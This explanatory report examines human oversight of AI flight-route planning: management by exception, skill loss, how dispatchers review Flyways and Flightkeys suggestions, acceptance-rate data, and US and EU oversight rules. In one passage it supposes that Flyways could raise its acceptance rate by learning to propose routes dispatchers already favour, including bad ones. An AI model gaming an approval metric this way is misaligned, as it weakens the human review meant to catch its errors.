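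An airline can use different designs for different flights, because *q* depends on the weather. Suppose the planner meets a brittle case on 10% of flights through scattered summer storms but on only 0.1% in settled weather. If a poor plan is 100 times as bad as an inefficient one, pilots should draw their own routes through the storms and receive suggestions the rest of the time. A dispatcher could make the switch after seeing storms in the forecast, so the planner would not need to detect that a particular gap was doubtful.

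### Approving every plan or stepping in for exceptions

In all three designs, the pilot has to choose a route before anything happens. An airline could instead let the planner act by itself and ask people to intervene only when something seems wrong. This arrangement, called management by exception, begins at about level 6 on the ten-level scale.

The idea of having people review only the unusual cases is older than computers. In 1911 the American engineer Frederick Taylor advised factory managers to have an assistant go through all the reports and point out anything unusually good or bad. Software later took over the assistant's job. This gives people fewer plans to check and keeps them from making good plans worse, since they don't see the plans that software doesn't flag.

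The weakness is that someone or something has to recognise the exception. Dekker and Woods define an anomaly as unexpected behaviour in the process itself, and an exception as a judgement that whoever is handling the situation may not be coping. In Case 3, the automatic design detected the anomaly, a storm on the original route, but had no means of detecting the exception, which was that the planner had responded with a dangerous route. Six of the ten pilots who had to choose a route rejected the planner's. They would never have seen that route if they had waited for the software to flag a problem.

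Suppose people who approve every plan catch 60% of the bad ones, as the pilots did in Case 3. Under management by exception, people see only the plans that software flags, so suppose they have more time and catch 90% of the bad ones they see. This catches more bad plans than approving every plan only if the software flags more than two-thirds of them.

Dekker and Woods tested management by exception for a proposed air traffic system. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, and controllers would take over only when necessary. The system didn't exist, so the researchers wrote pages from its future handbooks and drew still pictures of its radar screens. Four working controllers, with an average of almost 14 years' experience, studied the new rules along with a pilot and a dispatcher. The six then worked through an emergency together.

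In the emergency, one aircraft lost its radio while two streams of traffic were crossing. Its crew had just said they were starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had failed too, so nobody knew how high it was. The participants disagreed about whether it would head for its home base or the nearest suitable airport.

Four possible responses to the silent aircraft all had drawbacks, and one controller finally asked, "do we have to do anything?" One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart, but another objected that taking on so many at once would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each turn or climb would have swamped a busy controller with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled traffic, which one controller thought could make things worse. A general warning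 would have been little use because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

Dekker and Woods describe a double bind in deciding when controllers should take over from automation. Early in an emergency, controllers have little evidence to justify taking over, and they may have to restrict many aircraft because they don't know which ones the problem will affect. If they wait until they know, they may have too little time left to solve the problem. Automatic alarms have the same difficulty. A sensitive alarm goes off before anyone can tell whether the problem is real, but if it is made less sensitive, the situation is already getting worse when the controller is alerted.

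Experience may not help much either, because a controller who intervenes early never finds out whether the problem would have gone away without intervention. After a few close calls, controllers may intervene sooner, then gradually go back to waiting when the early interventions seem unnecessary.

We can learn from this evidence how the dilemma arises, but not how often it would cause trouble. A single group discussed still pictures with no time limit, and there was no comparison group that approved each action. Dekker and Woods report the same pattern in related sessions on storms, turbulence and loss of cabin pressure. They believe training could not remove the dilemma, but the sessions could not test this because the participants were new to the rules.

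Removing an approval step can also reduce how much people learn from each other, as Smith and colleagues describe in US flight planning. Under an earlier programme, airlines needed permission from the FAA's traffic managers for the routes they wanted. This made the two sides talk, so dispatchers learned about traffic problems and traffic managers learned what the airlines needed. Later rules let dispatchers choose routes unless a traffic manager objected. The airlines benefited, but less than they could have, because dispatchers were now making decisions without knowing enough about the traffic.

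Smith and colleagues want the people in control to have the relevant knowledge, whether that means sending them the information or moving control to those who already have it. They don't recommend going back to the earlier arrangement. They studied people approving other people's plans, but the principle can also apply to software. Software that can compare the winds along every possible route is well suited to searching for an efficient detour, but it should not decide whether an aircraft flies between two storms if it has no information about forecast error.

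### What happens to people's skills

People get less practice at planning when a computer does more of it. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, tested whether less practice makes people worse at flight-planning calculations. She and her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, later published the study as *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*.

Volz taught 59 students to work out headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel with an E6-B, a hand-held slide rule for pilots. Each student had to complete a practice test without errors before starting. They did similar calculations in five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 finished. Every student used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the middle three, one group kept using the slide rule, a second used a tablet that did the calculations in the second and fourth sessions, and a third used the tablet in all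 three.

| Group | Correct in the first session | Correct in the last session |
|---|---|---|
| Slide rule throughout | 73% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| Tablet in the middle three sessions | 78% | 37% |

The group that relied on the tablet declined more than the group that always worked by hand (p = 0.045). In the last session, the tablet group took about ten minutes, compared with seven for the manual group, and reported roughly twice the workload. While students had the tablet, they got about 95% of the answers right, so a supervisor could not have told from their results that they were losing the skill.

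Volz's claim that her prediction was fully supported is a little strong. The groups' scores in the last session did not differ significantly, and the p-value for the difference in decline is just below 0.05. The students who always worked by hand also got much worse, and most of their decline came before the second session. About half of the loss in the tablet group may therefore have been unrelated to the tablet.

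These students had only just learned the skill, and a pilot with years of practice might lose it more slowly. The experiment also tested arithmetic, not the judgement that pilots needed in Case 3. But judgement can depend on arithmetic. Pilots whom Volz interviewed said they let software produce the exact figures and made rough estimates themselves to judge whether those figures were plausible. A pilot who can no longer make such estimates has lost a way to catch the software's mistakes.

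Werfelman (2015) reports on a study led by Stephen Casner of NASA, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand had held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

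Skill loss could change the comparison between the automatic and sketching designs. If years of automatic suggestions raised the share of pilots who accept a poor route from 40% to 50%, the threshold for preferring the sketching design would fall from 1.3% to 1.0%, assuming a poor plan is 100 times as bad as an inefficient one. Pilots who sketch routes might also find more efficient ones with practice. No one has measured either effect in pilots who plan routes every day.

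An airline could use automatic suggestions on most flights and have pilots plan some routes by hand. It is mildly encouraging that the students who alternated scored almost as well in the last session as those who always used the slide rule. But neither group found out which of its answers were right, and both groups' scores fell by about a third or more, so pilots would probably need feedback on the routes they plan by hand.

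## What is the dispatcher's part when AI software proposes the route?

At some airlines, software automatically suggests routes to dispatchers. In the United States, the dispatcher decides whether to use each suggestion and shares responsibility for the plan with the captain. In the two largest sets of published figures, dispatchers turned down most suggestions, but nobody has measured whether they turned down the right ones.

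### What the software suggests, and when

Alaska Airlines began using Flyways AI, a planning tool from the start-up Air Space Intelligence, in 2021. The start-up now also works with Delta and United, according to WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Before Flyways, Alaska's dispatchers collected winds, weather and airspace restrictions from separate websites. One manager told the journalist Karen Kwon that a dispatcher might have 19 browser tabs open, and each dispatcher typically had about 20 flights to plan.

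Flyways puts this information in one place and predicts where traffic will build up. Air Space Intelligence lists weather, winds, turbulence, airspace limits and traffic volume among its inputs. The software also learns from decisions dispatchers made in similar conditions.

According to Alaska Business, Flyways automatically checks flights before departure and in the air, and recommends a route when it finds a better one. An alert might offer a slightly different path where a better wind saves seven minutes. If the dispatcher dismisses the alert, the software prompts them for a reason, such as the weather, which helps it adjust later suggestions.

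Of the three test-bed versions, Flyways is most like the automatic one, because the dispatcher doesn't have to ask for a suggestion. But it also has something in common with critiquing, because Kwon describes the alert as arriving while the dispatcher is already planning the route. The pilots in the experiment saw the computer's route before they had planned anything.

Other tools divide the work differently. At the cargo airline Kalitta Air, the dispatcher presses a button and the software calculates several routes at once, according to its vendor, Skywise (2026). This is closer to the constraints design, but it also gives the dispatcher alternatives to compare.

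American Airlines plans its flights with software from Flightkeys. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the airline in which the software also proposed plans that would produce fewer contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and can trap heat. A coloured border marked each flight with a large predicted effect. The dispatcher then saw one contrail-avoiding plan beside one or more ordinary plans.

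American's dispatchers had full authority over the flight plan but could see the contrail regions only from above. Without a side view, they found it hard to understand why the software had made certain changes. In two or three cases, a dispatcher adjusted a contrail-avoiding plan and sent the aircraft through the region the plan was meant to avoid.

### From the alert to the aircraft

Suppose that two hours before a domestic flight, Flyways offers a dispatcher the route that saves seven minutes. The dispatcher checks the route against the weather and traffic and accepts it. According to an anonymous post in *Using AI at Alaska*, a thread on an aviation forum, the dispatcher then has to enter the change in the airline's separate flight-planning system. The new route also requires a new fuel calculation.

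The dispatcher next issues the dispatch release, which contains the route, fuel, weight limits and weather. At the airlines that Munro and Mogford observed, the release was due 60 to 90 minutes before a domestic departure, and the route went to air traffic control 45 to 60 minutes before. The captain reviews the release and can accept it or ask for changes. Extra fuel is one of the most common requests.

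Air traffic control may still refuse the proposed route. Fortune (2021) reports that the FAA prefers aircraft to use certain routes, and that dispatchers know it may reject a more efficient alternative. Even an approved plan can change in the air. At American, dispatchers released 190 contrail-avoiding plans, but by the researchers' criteria, only 112 of those flights followed the plan closely enough.

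The later reviewers may know less about the suggestion than the dispatcher does. American's captains received a remark that the plan took contrails into account, but Sankar and colleagues suggest that pilots also need to see the contrail forecast to understand the manoeuvres. A captain can check such a plan for fuel and safety without being able to judge whether the change is worth making.

Air traffic control is getting its own software. In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract for two systems. One, SMART, will use airline schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion and recommend changes, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI-Enabled ATC Software*. In November, BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reported that the agency was extending SMART nationwide after a September trial.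 FAA specialists validate its recommendations, and controllers make the final decision. The controllers' union objects that the agency did not consult it on the design, testing or introduction, and 25 lawmakers have asked for a pause.

At Alaska, Delta and United, one company may therefore supply the software behind both the airline's proposal and the FAA's response. If the two systems share data or methods, both could miss the same problem, and air traffic control's approval would then be a weaker check on the dispatcher's route than it is now.

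### What airlines have reported

Most of the published results come from the airlines or their suppliers.

| Where and when | What happened to the suggestions | Reported benefit | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, six-month trial from mid-2020 | Dispatchers accepted 32% | Nearly half a million gallons of fuel | The airline |
| Alaska, January to September 2022 | No rate given | 2.7 minutes per flight | The airline |
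| Alaska, 2023 | Software found an option for 55% of flights | Over 1.2 million gallons | The airline and Air Space Intelligence |
| American, January to May 2025 | Dispatchers released 190 of 1,232 contrail-avoiding plans | 11.6% fewer contrails; no clear extra fuel use | Researchers, including staff of the airline, Flightkeys and Google |
| Kalitta, March 2026 | No rate given | Up to 10% in fuel savings per month | Skywise, the vendor |
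| FAA pilot, September 2026 | 180 flights rerouted | About 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons per flight | BigGo Finance |

Alaska's more recent claims about time and fuel savings are hard to reconcile with each other. WLRN reports that the airline saves tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. In the FAA's pilot program, saving ten minutes also saved nearly 80 gallons, or about 480 gallons an hour. At that rate, a million gallons corresponds to about 2,000 hours. Some of Alaska's routes may save time without saving much fuel, but most of them would have to do so to explain the gap.

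Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* gives Alaska's estimate that the AI routes were 5.3 minutes faster on average than human ones. A saving estimated when the dispatcher accepts a route can differ from the time the aircraft actually saves. The forum poster claimed that accepted routes saved less time than promised and that dispatchers were too busy to check. Another poster replied that the thread contained a fair amount of misinformation, so the claim is only a reason to measure actual flight times.

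American's trial is the only one in the table with a randomised control group. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each route between two cities to receive contrail-avoiding plans or not. After the trial, they used satellite images to identify the flights that had left visible contrails. Flights on routes assigned the new plans produced 11.6% fewer contrails per kilometre, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 20.3%.

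The released contrail-avoiding plans account for only about half of that difference. At the control group's rate per flight, the 1,232 flights would have left about 315,000 kilometres of contrail. They left 281,000, a reduction of roughly 33,000. The 190 flights with released contrail-avoiding plans account for about 16,000 of this, calculated here from the published distances. The rest came from flights on which the dispatcher had released an ordinary plan, so it was probably due to chance or differences between the routes. The researchers also tested for significance as if they had assigned each flight individually, which may make the result look firmer than it is.

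Contrails were 62% lower among the 112 flights flown as planned than in the control group. But dispatchers and crews had in effect selected these flights, which may have been the easy ones. To check this, Sankar and colleagues compared each flown path with the ordinary plan the software had produced for the same flight. This comparison gave a forecast reduction of 49%, so avoiding contrails does seem to work when a flight follows the plan.

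### What an acceptance rate leaves out

In Alaska Airlines' 2020 trial, the software found a better route 64% of the time and dispatchers used about 30% of those routes, so roughly one flight in five was changed. Fortune reported that the airline expected acceptance to rise as dispatchers got used to the tool. A higher rate could mean that the suggestions had improved, that dispatchers had learned which ones to trust, or that they had stopped checking them.

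Suppose that 80 of every 100 suggestions would improve a flight and 20 would make it worse. One dispatcher accepts 32 good suggestions and no bad ones. Another accepts 12 good ones and all 20 bad ones. Both accept 32% of the suggestions, but the first has improved 32 flights, while the second has improved 12 and made 20 worse.

Flyways learns from which routes dispatchers accept and reject, so it could raise its acceptance rate by proposing routes they already like. Kwon reports that some of the data has to be filtered out so that the software does not simply imitate the dispatchers. If dispatchers often accepted a certain kind of bad route, the software could learn to propose more routes of that kind.

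The reasons for a refusal tell us more than the number. American's dispatchers gave several in interviews after the trial:

- some contrail-avoiding plans involved climbs and descents in mid-flight, which dispatchers and crews preferred to avoid;
- a feature that helped dispatchers use the organised tracks across the North Atlantic did not work with these plans;
- turbulence made some plans undesirable;
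- dispatchers accepted fewer plans when they or the crew were busy.

The acceptance rate falls by the same amount whether a dispatcher rejects a plan because of turbulence, as the safety-valve argument expects, or is too busy to look at it. Participation was also voluntary, and the rate varied widely among dispatchers.

The share of flights that follow contrail-avoiding routes can vary greatly with circumstances. In a trial at Cathay Pacific, more than 80 of the just over 100 flights the airline had targeted followed such routes, according to Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*. Cathay sent the forecasts to pilots during the flight, and it may have chosen flights that could easily avoid contrails. We therefore can't conclude from the difference that Cathay's staff were less careful than American's, or that American's staff were too cautious.

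To find out whether dispatchers choose well, researchers would have to grade the plans dispatchers reject as well as the ones they accept. American's software stored both for many flights, so a panel of dispatchers could compare them without knowing which one had flown. The trial compared flights on routes assigned to the new plans with flights on other routes, rather than testing dispatchers' choices. No flight took the software's plan without review.

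In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, Jamil Akhtar finds little published on how dispatchers use AI predictions when they release a flight. Akhtar, a licensed dispatcher, also suggests that a recommendation may shape a dispatcher's first assessment of the situation, much as Smith and colleagues argued in 1997. Airlines may not be looking for this effect. In Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, a flight-planning vendor says airlines judge success by the number of flights each dispatcher plans per shift and the number of clicks each flight takes. Dispatchers could do well on both measures by approving every suggestion without reading it.

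### The 1994 forecast

Layton and colleagues judged full automation infeasible for the foreseeable future "given the current state of technology". Their two objections concerned uncertain events, such as storms, and the trade-off between safety, cost and comfort.

Software has since automated much of the planning before departure. Airbus (2022) announced that its subsidiary's flight-planning tool could plan and file a flight automatically. Slides published the same year by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describe a rival system, Lido Flight 4D, and state that some flights will be planned, filed and dispatched "without human intervention". KLM moved to a newer version of Lido in April 2025, according to Aircraft IT's *Lido Flight 4D Integrated Flight Support (IFS) now in use at KLM* (2025). Lufthansa Systems, which makes Lido, describes a system that generates the plans, monitors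 the flights and alerts a dispatcher to problems it cannot resolve. In 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight released similar features, including one called Auto Dispatch.

These tools go further than the automatic design and use management by exception. The descriptions come from vendors, who don't report how often the software handles difficult cases correctly or how often it fails to alert someone when it should. Planning an ordinary flight before departure is also easier than rerouting an airborne flight around a growing storm, the task Layton and colleagues had in mind.

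American's contrail trial shows how far one of their two objections has weakened. The software multiplied the forecast probability that a contrail would form by the warming expected if it did, then added the result to the cost of the flight at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A plan with 20 tonnes of probability-weighted warming cost an extra $1,000, so the software would propose a route that burned up to $1,000 more fuel to avoid it. Over many flights, the forecast probabilities matched satellite observations.

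The same method could have penalised flying through the gap between the two storms in Case 3. It would have needed a reliable probability that the gap would close, and someone would have had to decide how heavily to penalise an aircraft being caught there. Airlines can learn from thousands of wrong contrail forecasts because each one only wastes some fuel or leaves a cloud, but they can't collect evidence about closing storms that way.

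The forecast has held for more than 30 years, in that US dispatchers still make the final choice, but technology only partly explains this. According to Kwon, Alaska's dispatchers have a union, and the airline assured it from the start that the software would not take their jobs. Neither Alaska nor Air Space Intelligence planned a fully autonomous version. The dispatchers' continued presence therefore doesn't prove that software couldn't do the job alone.

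### Who answers for the route in the United States

Under US rules, the captain and dispatcher share operational control, which Munro and Mogford, following the regulations, define as "authority over initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight". The rules give software no such authority. The captain and dispatcher must both sign the release, so an airline covered by these rules can't use a tool that dispatches flights without human intervention, however good the tool is.

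The rule requires two qualified people to be present and to believe that the flight can be made safely. It doesn't require the airline to show that their review improves the software's routes. A dispatcher's licence is evidence of knowledge and skill, but the experiments with pilots and radiologists showed that skilled people can still make a good system's choices worse.

Keeping a human in the loop may even reduce the evidence a company has to produce. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told Kwon that Flyways needed no additional FAA oversight because it only assisted people within an existing process. Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, gave two more reasons for light scrutiny, that route planning is not mission-critical and that the FAA reviews the routes anyway. Buckendorf's argument is reasonable if the dispatcher catches the software's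 errors, but if nobody measures whether that happens, the regulator is relying on the safety-valve argument.

### What European rules ask of human oversight

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems by how much authority the person keeps. A tool that suggests a route and leaves the choice to a dispatcher would belong to the lowest level, in which AI assists a person. EASA asks developers of decision-support tools to provide explanations that users can understand in time to act on them, and to indicate how reliable an output is. The flight-planning test bed did not indicate reliability in Case 3.

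EASA's guidance goes further than the US release rule because EASA asks for evidence of how the software behaves and what the user can understand. But the guidance is not binding law, and it doesn't include a test in which a reviewer has to choose better than the software.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This awareness may not be enough, because in the training experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, teaching people about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes.

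Article 14 probably doesn't apply to an airline's route-planning tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic but doesn't mention air traffic or flight dispatch. The Act affects aviation products indirectly, by requiring the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. This requirement covers rules on aircraft airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not airline operations.

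The high-risk duties have also not started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even once the duties apply, a company could comply with Article 14 by giving a trained person the means to overrule the system, without testing whether that person overrules it at the right times.
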